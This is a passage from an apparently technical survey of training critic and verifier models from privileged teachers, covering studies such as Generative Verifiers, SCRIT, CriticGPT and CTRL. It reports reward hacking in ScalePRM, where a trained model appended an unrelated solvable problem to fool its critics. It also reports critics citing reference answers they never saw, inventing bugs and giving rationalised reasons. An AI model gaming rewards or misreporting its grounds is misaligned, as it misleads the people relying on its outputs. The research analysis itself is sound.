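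The general idea is older than these systems. Robert and Qader trace privileged self-distillation to the theory of learning using privileged information, which Vapnik and Vashist introduced in 2009. In their framework, each training example has an ordinary input, a label and an additional description available only during training, such as a doctor's notes on a scan. In the version for support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, the description helps estimate how difficult each example is, so the classifier can tolerate errors on the difficult ones. As with the value function, the extra information guides learning without becoming the target. A critic's developer could similarly use reference solutions to judge which errors are hard to spot and give them less weight.

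### A language agent with a privileged teacher

Choudhury and Sodhi (2025), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, applied this approach to language models that act step by step. One of their test environments, ALFWorld, is a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, writes a reason and an action at each step. The teacher, GPT-4o, reviews the student's failed attempts using a list of the objects' locations and rewrites the reasons and actions that need correcting. The student then trains on the corrections and plays again, as in DAgger.

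The teacher's instructions forbid it to reveal what it knows. If the student looks for a mug in the toaster when the mug is on shelf 3, the teacher writes that mugs are often on shelves or in cabinets and suggests starting with a shelf, without saying which one. The teacher chose the shelf because it knew the answer, so the stated reason is a rationalisation. Over many games, though, such corrections reflect where mugs usually are, which helps a student that has to search.

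After the first round of corrections, the student's success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 65.7% to 91.0%. It fell to 83.6% after the second round and rose to 91.8% after the third. GPT-4o, the teacher, scored 65.7% without the list, so the student outperformed the unaided teacher, which is a weaker result than outperforming the teacher with its privileged information.

Choudhury and Sodhi also derived a bound on how well the student must do:

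$$\frac1T J(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac1T J(\pi^E)-H(\pi^E)\big[\epsilon(\pi^E,T)+\gamma(N)\big].$$

$J(\pi)$ and $J(\pi^E)$ are the total rewards of the student and the teacher over $T$ steps. The realisability gap $\epsilon$ measures how far the teacher's actions are from anything a policy with the student's information could do. $H$ reflects how hard it is to recover after departing from the teacher's behaviour, and $\gamma(N)$ is a training error that shrinks over $N$ rounds. Giving the teacher more privileged information can improve its reward but can also widen $\epsilon$.

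They tested this trade-off with teachers that used different amounts of the privileged information. The student started with a 65.7% success rate. This rose to 73.1% with a teacher that used very little of the information and to 91% with one in the middle of the range, but fell to 5.2% with the teacher that used the most.

In ALFWorld, a student that looks on the wrong shelf reads that it is empty and can try another, so a reasonable guess that turns out wrong wastes only a few moves. A critic that writes its critique in one go gets no such feedback. A restrained teacher for this critic would see the reference solution but write only objections that a reader could confirm from the candidate answer alone.

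## Mathematics verifiers taught by a teacher holding a correct solution

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a mathematics critic using a teacher whose prompt contained a problem, a candidate solution and a second solution that reached the correct answer. They instructed the teacher to use the second solution to find mistakes in the first.

Verifiers at the time were usually classifiers that read a solution and returned a score. This one writes a rationale that goes through the solution step by step, then answers "Yes" if the solution is correct or "No" if it isn't. Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes", averaged over 32 rationales. A user can generate many solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest score.

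The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, wrote the candidate solutions and the rationales. Zhang and colleagues found that when it wrote rationales without a reference solution, many of those with the right verdict were still poor, since a random guess is right half the time. They therefore gave Gemini the reference solution, and still discarded rationales with the wrong verdict. They then trained smaller Gemma models on the remaining rationales with no reference in the prompt, which they write leaves "no train/test mismatch".

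That is true of the prompts, which have the same form in training and in use. But the rationales still depend on the reference, because the teacher could see it when writing them. How much this matters depends on whether the verifier can derive what the teacher read in the reference.

### Where the "Expected Answer" comes from

The teacher's prompt labels the reference solution "Expected Answer". The verifier learned to write this label, although its own prompt contains no expected answer. It has to calculate or guess what follows the label.

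In one published example, the verifier calculates the answer itself. The problem gives a line as $x=8+2t$, $y=-1+3t$ and asks for the form $y=mx+b$. The candidate solution substitutes $t=(x-8)/2$ correctly but simplifies the result to $\frac{3}{2}x-\frac{23}{2}$. The verifier writes out the expected line as $-1+(3x-24)/2=-1+3x/2-12=3x/2-13$, which is correct, and rejects the candidate's version. The problem comes from MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, and the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems, so it could hardly have memorised the answer.

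But the verifier was much less reliable on this problem than the example suggests. Its average score was 0.438, which 14 firm approvals and 18 firm rejections would give, so nearly half of its rationales seem to have accepted the faulty line.

The verifier practiced this kind of calculation during training. Zhang and colleagues also trained it to write correct solutions from scratch, which improved its verification on every task they tried. A verifier that can solve a problem can work out the expected answer itself, so for grade-school problems it can recover most of the information in the reference solution.

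But the verifier doesn't always do the calculation. In an example about a swimmer's times, it marks each step of a correct solution as correct without working through any of them. It then writes that the expected answer "is also 54 minutes". The teacher could have written this after looking at the reference solution, but the verifier had no reference and hadn't derived an answer to compare. The model that Yang and colleagues found citing a reference solution it hadn't been given made the same kind of claim.

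The verifier raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4% when it chose among 16 solutions, and on MATH from 28% to 44.6% when it chose among 32. It also outperformed Gemini 1.0 Pro without a reference, even though Gemini was larger and had written the rationales the verifier was trained on. Zhang and colleagues report that verifiers trained on rationales written with the reference did significantly better than those trained on ones written without it.

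The contribution of the rationales is less clear. On abstract algebra questions, the verifier raised accuracy from 37.9% to 53.5%, but a classifier trained only on the verdicts reached 50.0%. The classifier also achieved most of the gain on easier mathematics. The verifier's advantage over the classifier grew with difficulty, from 0.5 points on elementary mathematics to 3.5 on abstract algebra, which is some evidence that writing out the calculation helps when familiar patterns are not enough.

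Zhang and colleagues also trained verifiers for two simple word tasks, for which a program could write perfect rationales. For the task of joining the last letters of several words, the rationale contains questions such as whether "b" is the last letter of "J a c o b". The verifier can answer all of these from its own prompt, so nothing in the target text depends on hidden information. These verifiers chose almost as well as a perfect judge would, even on longer lists than they had trained on. The comparison shows what fine-tuning can achieve without a hidden reference, but it doesn't isolate the reference's effect, because the tasks are also much easier than mathematics.

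### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*Generative Verifiers* prints fifteen rationales in full. All of them reach the right verdict, but at least four give faulty reasons.

- Someone spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The candidate solution correctly adds these up to 7.5 hours, then forgets to convert the 90 minutes when it calculates a percentage. The verifier catches the second step but also rejects the first, and gives as its correction the same sum the candidate had written.
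- In a problem about buying ice cream, the verifier's expected solution arrives at 6 scoops in one line and gives the answer as 4 in the next. It still rejects the candidate's answer of 3, with an averaged score of only 0.05 for "Yes".
- A candidate claims that $\sqrt{53}=\sqrt{49+4}=\sqrt{49}+\sqrt{4}=9$. The verifier rejects the first equality, which is true, because "$\sqrt{53}$ is a prime number". It rejects the second, which is the actual mistake, only because it follows from the first.
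- John was twice as old as Jim 20 years ago and is now 28. The candidate sets up the wrong equation and concludes that Jim is 44. The verifier approves the equation and everything else up to the last line, then correctly calculates that Jim is 24 and blames the last line for not matching.

In the last case, the verifier solved the problem itself. It checked the candidate's final answer, since a different answer would have changed its verdict. It did not check the steps, and a user who trusted the critique would look for the mistake in the wrong place.

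Zhang and colleagues' filter would let all four of these rationales into a training set, because it checks only the verdict. It also removes fewer bad critiques when the teacher knows the answer. Suppose a teacher without the reference finds the real error in 40 of 100 wrong solutions and guesses the verdict on the other 60, inventing an error whenever it guesses "wrong". The filter removes about 30 incorrect guesses, so 40 of the remaining 70 critiques, or 57%, are sound. A teacher with the reference knows that all 100 solutions are wrong, so the filter removes nothing, and the training set is cleaner only if this teacher finds the real error in more than 57 of them. The reference therefore has to help the teacher find the error as well as reveal that one exists. The better results with references suggest that they did help Gemini find errors in grade-school problems.

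The filter also keeps a solution only if more than half of its rationales agree with an automatic answer checker. This majority rule doesn't test the reasoning in the rationales either, because a teacher that knows the answer will usually agree with the checker whatever its reasons. The rule exists partly because the checker accepts solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. If most rationales reject such a solution, the rule removes it from the training set, which avoids a misleading label but also loses an example that could have taught the verifier to reject bad reasoning behind a right answer.

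### Critiques that have to lead to a correction

SCRIT, a method from Tang and colleagues, judges a critique by its correction as well as its verdict. The teacher first analyses the reference solution, noting the main concepts and likely mistakes. It then goes through the candidate solution until it finds an error, gives a verdict, and writes a correction that keeps the candidate's work up to that error. Finally, the same model checks the correction without the reference, and SCRIT keeps the critique only if the model finds no errors.

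This should catch a critique that approves every step and then rejects the answer, because the critique's correction will still contain the mistake it missed. But the final check relies on the model's unaided judgement, which Tang and colleagues had found approved wrong solutions too often. A teacher that knows the right answer can also steer a correction towards it without understanding the mistake.

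The training examples leave out both the reference solution and the analysis that helped the teacher write its step-by-step comments, so the critic learns to write such comments without first writing an analysis.

About half of the critiques passed the check, including 92% of those for GSM8K problems but only 27% of those for olympiad problems. The training set therefore leans towards problems the model finds easy, which may have helped. In a separate test, training on problems where several models mostly agreed on the answer gave a score of 42.3 for locating errors, compared with 38.1 for problems where they disagreed. Tang and colleagues suggest that critiques of easier problems are more precise. The gap is also what we would expect if a critic learns best from references it could have worked out itself.

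The table compares Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct before and after training. "Corrections" is the percentage of solutions for which the critic reached a correct answer, averaged over three test sets. "Locating errors" is an F1 score, which combines accuracy on wrong solutions with accuracy on right ones.

| Training critiques | Corrections | Locating errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Written without a reference, up to 170,000 | 55.1 | 38.7 |
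| Written with a reference, 10,000 | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| The same, without the final check | 56.0 | 37.2 |
| Written with a reference, 170,000 | 58.3 | 45.1 |

Critiques written without a reference gave about 40% of the gain in corrections that critiques written with one gave, but only about an eighth of the gain in locating the faulty step. Planting errors in correct solutions did worse still, with corrections falling to 49.0.

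The final check also mattered. Without it, a critic trained on 10,000 examples located errors no better than the untrained model. At that scale, showing the teacher the reference solution was not enough to make its critiques useful for teaching a critic to locate errors.

Both measures depend partly on how well the critic solves problems. The critic is credited with locating an error only if it names the step that human annotators marked, or one next to it, and its correction reaches the right answer. Tang and colleagues added the second condition after finding critiques in which the critic named the marked step without understanding the mistake. In one, the critic named the right step in a solution to a handshake problem but changed the answer to 22, when the correct answer was 12. The condition makes lucky guesses less likely to count. But the training examples also contain many corrected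 solutions, so some of the improvement may come from better problem-solving.

The correction score rose most on solutions known to be wrong, from 39.7% to 50.0%. It rose from 57.7% to 62.1% on a balanced set, and only from 61.7% to 62.9% on the model's own solutions. The model's own solutions are probably the hardest for a critic to check without a reference. If the model got a problem wrong because it misunderstands the topic, it will tend to repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its solution.

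Tang and colleagues used other models to compute the reference answers, and when they had people check 100 of them, about 85% were correct. A teacher shown a wrong reference may confidently explain an error that isn't there.

### Labels from repeated checking

A teacher can also improve on a single check, without seeing the answer, by checking a solution many times. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained critics that mark every step of a solution as correct or incorrect. They had a 32-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen3-32B, check each solution 16 times, and used the majority judgement on each step as its label. They then picked one of the checks that agreed with the majority on every step as the training example for a 14-billion-parameter critic.

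This teacher gets the same information as the critic, but the critic may still fail to match it because the teacher uses a larger model and more computing time. For comparison, Rahman and colleagues also made labels with the correct final answer in the teacher's prompt. The table shows the critics' F1 scores on ProcessBench, a benchmark that requires the critic to find the earliest error that human experts marked, or say that there is none.

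| How the teacher made the labels | Critic that only marks steps | Critic that also explains each mark |
|---|---|---|
| One check, no answer | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Correct answer in the prompt | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Majority of 16 checks, no answer | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Giving the teacher the answer improved the labels, but repeated checking improved them more. The difference between the two methods was 1.1 points for the critic that only marks steps and 2.5 points for the one that writes explanations. This pattern would be expected from the imitation gap, since written explanations would contain more traces of an answer the critic can't see, but two comparisons are not much evidence.

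Rahman and colleagues argue for another explanation, that a teacher who knows the answer fixates on it and marks bad steps as correct when the solution's final answer is right, and good steps as incorrect when it is wrong. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They labelled 788 steps by hand, and the majority labels agreed with theirs on 89% of them, against 76% for labels from a single check. They report no such figure for labels made by a teacher who had the answer.

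The comparison is also not quite fair to the informed teacher, which apparently checked each solution once while the other teacher had 16 attempts. Rahman and colleagues did not test the informed teacher with 16 checks. Their informed teacher also saw only the final answer, whereas the teachers in *Generative Verifiers* and SCRIT saw worked solutions. The experiment shows that repeated checking can replace a known answer, but not that knowing the answer does harm.

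A majority label is wrong whenever the teacher makes the same mistake in most of its checks. A 9–7 vote also produces the same label as a unanimous one, so the critic gets no information about which steps the teacher's checks disagreed on.

In *ScalePRM*, the benchmark scores also failed to reveal a serious flaw in the critics. When Rahman and colleagues used the critics' verdicts as the reward for training a problem-solving model, the model learned to add an unrelated problem it could solve to the end of its answer. The critics judged the added problem instead of the assigned one and gave such answers full marks, while the model's accuracy on tests fell to almost zero. Strict rules on the format of answers stopped this. Training with rewards from the critic that writes explanations then produced an average accuracy of 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when the rewards were based on the true answers.

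ProcessBench also gives credit for naming the right step even if the critic can't say what should replace it. Rahman and colleagues list an average score of 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model SCRIT starts from. The model averages 41.3 on the same four groups of problems under Tang and colleagues' rule that the correction must also work. Its score on the olympiad problems drops from 54.6 to 25.5. The prompts may have differed, and a critic can understand a mistake without being able to finish a hard problem. Still, naming the right step is weak evidence that the rest of a critique is sound.

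### How often a reported error is real

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a more direct audit. A 4-billion-parameter model listed the errors in partial and complete solutions that ended in wrong answers, and an 8-billion-parameter model with access to the correct answer judged whether each error was real. Depending on the group of solutions, 73% to 81% of the listed errors were real, so roughly a quarter were false, even though every solution went wrong somewhere.

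The audit leniently counted an accusation as real even if the step only repeated or built on an earlier mistake, and it did not measure how many errors the critic missed. The judge was itself a small model and could be wrong.

The critic in this audit did not see the correct answer. CriticOPD, the training method the paper proposes, gives the critic the answer, but the paper does not audit that version, so the figures are not evidence about the soundness of an informed teacher. They show that a small model can often spot errors unaided. When the same model tried to continue the solutions from various points, its success rate ranged from 7% to 93%, but its claims of error were about equally accurate across that range.

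CriticOPD uses critiques to train a model that solves problems. The model sees a critique and the correct answer, rewrites its failed solution, and learns from the rewrite. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 54.6% on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.7% when given only the critique and 48.7% when given only the answer. The answer-only score was below the 50.1% from ordinary on-policy distillation, probably because, according to the paper, a model given only the answer writes it down without fixing the derivation. A critic's teacher likewise skips the derivation when it only compares answers.

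*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) tests critics that could see a reference solution. The critics read wrong solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems and quoted up to five sentences to mark where the reasoning failed. A critic succeeded on a solution if any quote fell within five sentences of an error that one strong model had flagged and another had confirmed. Depending on the type of problem, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 57% to 67% of solutions, Qwen3-8B on 22% to 27%, and Qwen3-1.7B, which had written the solutions, on 18% to 21%.

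The critics also knew that every solution was wrong, so a filter on verdicts would have accepted nearly all of these critiques, even though a large majority of those from the smaller models pointed to the wrong place.

Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the smaller models' failures mainly to practical problems, such as paraphrasing instead of quoting. Those problems can't be the whole explanation, because on the logic puzzles 99% of Qwen3-8B's critiques had the right format and 96% of its quotes matched the text, but it still pointed near a real error in only 26% of solutions.

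One critique by Qwen3-1.7B shows that a teacher given the answer can still make little use of it. On a puzzle about which of six people always lie, the model lists five "errors", comments after each that the student's reasoning is correct, and then gives the reference answer as its own conclusion. That answer contradicts several of the statements the model has just approved.

In another critique, the same model uses the reference solution to explain correctly why the answer to a calculus problem should be 1. But it fails to connect that explanation to the student's work, quoting the student's final answer and a line from its own instructions instead of the faulty step.

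The reference helped even less when the model did not write a critique. Maniparambil and colleagues put the reference in the prompt and measured the probability the model gave to each word of the student's solution, as in privileged self-distillation. The reference changed these probabilities only slightly more at the errors than elsewhere, and the change did not reliably distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem. When the prompt contained GPT-5.2's critique instead, the model gave clearly lower probabilities to the text following the errors. GPT-5.2 had seen the same reference, but it had also compared it with the solution.

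Critiques that are often misplaced can still help train a solver. Maniparambil and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on larger ones. It scored 56.7% when the informed teacher only supplied probabilities, 59.3% when the model also critiqued its own attempts, and 60.6% when a stronger model wrote the critiques. A solver can gain from misplaced critiques because it still learns to write solutions, but a critic trained on them would learn to write misplaced critiques.

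## Code critics taught from planted bugs and test results

A critique is easier to judge when someone has planted the error. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used this idea to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. OpenAI pays contractors to compare ChatGPT's answers and trains ChatGPT on their ratings. CriticGPT was meant to help those contractors notice mistakes.

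To produce the training data, contractors took programs written by ChatGPT, added a subtle bug to each, and then described the bug as if they had just found it in a code review. In one example, a function that should create several separate empty lists instead repeats a single list, so a change to one changes them all. McAleese and colleagues also asked contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

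A developer could simply fine-tune a critic on these descriptions. CriticGPT's training used them differently:

1. A model writes three critiques of the altered program.
2. The contractor who planted the bug compares them with a fourth critique, made from their own description. They rate each one on whether it mentions the planted bug, misses other serious problems, or contains nitpicks or invented problems, and on its overall quality.
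3. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
5. When CriticGPT reviews a new program, a search procedure repeatedly makes it quote a piece of code and comment on it, and keeps the continuations with the best scores. It then picks one of 28 critiques by adding a bonus for each quoted passage to the reward model's score.

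None of these steps trains CriticGPT to reproduce a contractor's text, so it learned about the planted bugs through the ratings. But the reward model has less information than the people it learns from. The contractor knew which line had changed, while the search uses the reward model on programs whose bugs nobody has described. When the reward model can't determine whether a claimed bug is real, its best prediction is the average rating of claims that look similar, much as an imitator's best guess is its teacher's average. A plausible false claim therefore scores higher than it would if the reward model could identify it as false.

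### Planted bugs and natural ones

On programs with planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when prompted to write a critique, still caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the human reviews were short, and secondarily because the reviewers had gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries.

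The advantage was smaller on natural bugs, which were errors that ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these bugs to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. These bugs suit human reviewers because a person had already found each one. But CriticGPT had also adapted to the planted bugs, and without the search it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them.

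McAleese and colleagues also trained a critic only on ratings of critiques of unmodified programs, and it did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. They suspect the ratings were too noisy, because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. In contrast, planted errors had made Tang and colleagues' mathematics critic worse. One difference is that Tang's critic imitated critiques of planted errors, while McAleese's contractors used planted bugs to judge critiques written by a model.

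If the edits that planted bugs left obvious traces, the critic could also have learned to detect those traces instead of the bugs. To test this, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small classifiers did poorly, and larger ones did better. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught about 54% of the planted bugs, so they were not relying only on whatever signs of tampering the classifier had learned.

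### Why code critics invent bugs

CriticGPT also reports bugs that do not exist. Its review of an encryption program correctly flags that the code discards a tag needed to detect tampering with the message. The review also flags the name under which the program imports its encryption library, although that is the library's standard name. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one comment in this review is invented.

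Critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, and longer critiques contained more of both. A larger bonus for each quoted passage therefore makes CriticGPT more thorough but less accurate. Despite this trade-off, contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques ended up with fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone and caught a similar number of bugs. They often deleted comments but seldom added any.

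Even a perfectly calibrated critic would report some false bugs if missing a real one cost enough. Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's later code reviewer, say that a comment should maximise

$$P\,S - V - (1-P)\,F,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ is the cost it saves if so, $V$ is the cost of checking it and $F$ is the additional cost of a false alarm. The comment is worth making when $P$ exceeds $(V+F)/(S+F)$. If a real bug costs 10, checking costs 1 and a false alarm costs a further 2, the threshold is 25%. At that threshold, three of every four comments would be false.

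According to the averaging result, a critic that imitates people who know where the bug is will confidently invent bugs. CriticGPT was trained on such people's ratings rather than to imitate them, and it invented bugs less often than ChatGPT, which had not had this training. The ratings therefore seem to have reduced invention. The reward model's averaging may explain some of the bugs CriticGPT still invents, but there are other explanations.

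The contractors knew which bug they had planted, but not whether a critique's other complaints were true. They agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it contained nitpicks. The ratings therefore probably rewarded catching the planted bug more reliably than they penalised false complaints. The search also pushes towards false complaints, because at its usual setting it produces about four comments on a program that may have only one bug.

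Another explanation is that most of the training programs contained a bug, so the critic had few chances to learn when to approve. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show how strong this effect can be without a better-informed teacher in the reinforcement-learning stage. Their model reads a short Python function and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and gives an input on which it fails. A program runs the function on that input and rewards the model if the failure is real. The answer "correct" always earns a fixed reward, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs.

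Before reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter model called 80% of correct programs correct. After 30 steps of training on buggy programs alone, that figure fell to zero. The training set had no correct programs, so the reward never penalised the model for calling a correct program buggy. This result comes from a single run.

Including correct programs in training helped only if the reward for finding bugs was not too high. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models on equal numbers of correct and buggy programs. When a bug report on a buggy program initially earned twice as much reward on average as the answer "correct", both models ended up calling 78% to 79% of correct programs correct. When it earned three times as much, they called 45% and 52% correct, because learning to report bugs in buggy programs also made them report bugs in correct ones.

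Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, found a similar effect in models that repair programs. They trained the models only on buggy programs, rewarding them for passing tests, and then asked them to fix programs that were already correct. A 4-billion-parameter model left 30.6% of these unchanged before training and 19.3% afterwards. The extra edits were unnecessary but mostly harmless, since the share of programs the model broke fell slightly, from 19.3% to 17.8%.

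When Zhan and colleagues also rewarded the model for editing only the lines that needed repair, it left 48.0% of correct programs unchanged, although it still had no correct programs to train on. A model trained without correct examples therefore doesn't have to invent bugs if the reward discourages unnecessary changes.

CriticGPT's main tests can't show how often it reports bugs in correct code, since all the programs in them had known bugs. The closest evidence comes from ChatGPT answers, mostly without code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported problems in one of these answers, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings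 only 6% of the time.

CriticGPT found real mistakes that people had missed, but most of its objections to these answers did not reveal a serious problem. The 24% may include some false objections that the contractors believed. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, acknowledges that invented problems sometimes lead people to make labelling mistakes.

### CTRL, from imitation to reward

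CTRL, the method introduced in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, does fine-tune its critic on an informed teacher's texts. The teacher and the critic both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model. A program first tests a candidate solution and turns the result into a hint for the teacher:

- If the solution passes every test, the hint says that it is correct and recommends brief praise.
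- If it fails every test, the hint recommends asking for a fresh start.
- If it fails some tests, the hint gives an input with the expected and actual outputs.
- If it crashes, the hint gives the code responsible and the error message.

The prompt instructs the teacher not to mention the hint, and a filter removes critiques that mention it. But a teacher given the result of a program failing on an empty list can still write that the program mishandles empty lists without citing that result.

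The critic trains on these critiques without seeing the hints. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it writes eight critiques of each solution, and a fixed copy of the original model uses each one to revise the solution. A critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. This rewards the critic for helping to repair the program, even if its verdict on the original was wrong.

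The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. The first three columns are percentages of all solutions. The last is an F1 score for the critic's verdicts, averaged over passing and failing programs.

| Critique used for one revision | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs broken | Passing after revision | Verdict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88 | – |
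| Untrained critic | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 | 61.2 |
| Critic after fine-tuning | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 | 68.6 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 | 69.1 |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 3.88 | 0.00 | 11.76 | – |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the verdict score but did not increase the number of passing programs. The fine-tuned critic led to more repairs than the untrained one, but also to more damage. Only 7.88% of the solutions were initially correct, so breaking 3.03% of all solutions meant breaking 38% of the correct ones. That share was 23% with the untrained critic and 11% after reinforcement learning.

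The untrained critic broke no correct programs when it could see the test results. When it asks for a rewrite from scratch, it has seen the program fail, so the rewrite has little working code to break. A critic that has learned to imitate these requests without seeing the results may wrongly guess that a program fails, and the rewrite it asks for can break a working program. This would explain why training on informed critiques increased the damage, though the experiment did not isolate the effect of these requests.

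The paper probably reverses the labels on its verdict scores. It reports that fine-tuning raised the critic's F1 score on passing programs from 88.2 to 95.5, and that reinforcement learning then lowered it to 93.2. For failing programs, it reports a rise from 34.2 to 41.3 and then to 45.0. These labels can't be right if about 8% of the programs pass, as they did before revision, because a score of 88 on so small a class would require a score above 98 on the failing programs.

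If so, a critic that rejected every program would score about 96 on the failing ones, so the 95.5 is not impressive. The scores for the rare passing programs are more informative, and fine-tuning accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement there. A critic can raise this score by approving fewer wrong programs, even if it also rejects more correct ones. That would fit both the better verdicts and the greater damage after fine-tuning.

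After reinforcement learning, the critic produced as many passing programs as the untrained critic that could see test results. But a critique can earn the reward without being true. One published critique concerns a program that should count a binary string's substrings that have at most $k$ zeros or at most $k$ ones. The program counts the two groups and adds the totals, so it counts substrings in both groups twice.

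The critique mentions the overlap but also includes the false claim that the program doesn't consider every substring. It then recommends trying every substring with nested loops. That advice leads to a correct count even if the reader ignores the diagnosis, so the critic isn't penalized for the false claim.

Other measurements also suggest that the critic learned to recommend new solutions. On CodeContests, programs revised after its critiques had an average similarity of 0.31 to the originals, compared with 0.48 when the untrained model critiqued its own work. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, 16.6% of programs exceeded the time limit after its critiques, compared with 10.5% before revision. Advice such as trying every substring can make programs slower.

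How much the critic's advice helped also depended on which model received it. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, CTRL's critic raised the pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o reached 35.4% with the untrained critic's advice and 33.4% with the trained critic's. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains the critic and the model that writes the code together, so the critic keeps training on that model's current programs.

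*Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) compares imitation and reward more directly, using an agent that tries inputs on unfamiliar code to work out what the code does. Fine-tuning the agent on examples from a teacher that had the answer made it worse. Rewarding the agent's own attempts improved it substantially when the judge assigning the rewards had the answer, but made it worse when the judge did not.

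### Reading code and predicting test results

The location of a planted bug is hidden from the critic, but a careful reader can often find it in the code, as with the function that repeats a single list. Test results are also hidden, and to predict one the critic has to think of an input that might make the program fail, then run the program on it or trace what the program would do. A pass is harder to predict than a failure, since a program that works on one input may fail on another.

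Tracing is feasible for short programs. One of Bottman and Oblomkov's buggy functions uses $n-2$ instead of $n-1$ to calculate the $n$th term of an arithmetic progression. With a first term of 1 and a step of 2, it gives the fifth term as 7 instead of 9. Before reinforcement learning, their 3-billion-parameter model had trained on buggy programs paired with inputs that made them fail. When it called a new buggy program buggy, the input it gave was valid 73.5% of the time. But it sometimes called buggy programs correct. That was its most likely answer for the progression function, and only three of eight sampled answers gave a valid failing input.

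CTRL's competition problems are much harder to trace, and its critiques were limited to 768 tokens during reinforcement learning, which left little room to follow a loop through a long input. A critic with more time and space might have recovered more of what its teacher learned from the test results.

McAleese and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried an early critic on competition code. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs passed its tests, without running the code, and the critiques did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing time, because it wrote only one critique of each program, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working program.

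Trębacz and colleagues later judged CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment. They found that a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code. They also keep the reviewer that people use separate from the automatic checks that help train code-writing models. Those checks can use extra information about the task, and more false alarms are acceptable in training. The reviewer has to work with the information available during the review and keep its users' trust.

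## A critic of research ideas whose teacher was told the outcome

Bai and colleagues built their critic for agents that improve machine-learning systems by trial and error. At each step, a model proposes a change to the current program (the parent) and writes the changed version (the child). The agent then trains and scores the child, and keeps it if it beats the parent. Machine-learning experiments usually take much longer than a program's tests, so the critic predicts whether the child will beat the parent, and the agent can skip runs that are unlikely to help.

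The critic reads a description of the task, a list of criteria, and summaries of the parent and child. A separate model writes the summaries and leaves out any claim about how well the change will work. In one case, the parent is an image classifier with a standard activation function, and the child replaces this with a function whose shape the network adjusts during training. The critic compares parent and child on each criterion and decides how much each criterion matters. It then predicts whether the child will do better than the parent, the same or worse, and if better, whether the improvement will be big, medium or small.

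### Three levels of help

The teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had up to three chances to explain each of about 12,500 results:

1. It wrote eight critiques without knowing the result. If any of them had exactly the right verdict, including the size of an improvement, Bai and colleagues kept one. These "Sampled" cases made up 44.4% of the total.
2. If all eight were wrong, a hint ruled out the most common wrong verdict and Gemini wrote eight more. This produced a match in another 31.6% of cases, called "Revised".
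3. If those also failed, the prompt revealed the result and told Gemini to write reasoning consistent with it. These "Guided" cases were the remaining 23.9%.

The Guided critiques are hindsight rationales, meaning reasoning written to fit a known verdict. Gemini wrote each one after getting the verdict wrong 16 times and then being told the answer.

Revealing the answer after a failed attempt goes back to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They trained a model on its own explanations of answers it had been shown, as if it had found the answers unaided. Adding these explanations raised its accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on commonsense questions and from 10.1% to 10.7% on grade-school mathematics. But they warn that when a question has few possible answers, many explanations that reach the right one are poor, and they had no way to filter these out.

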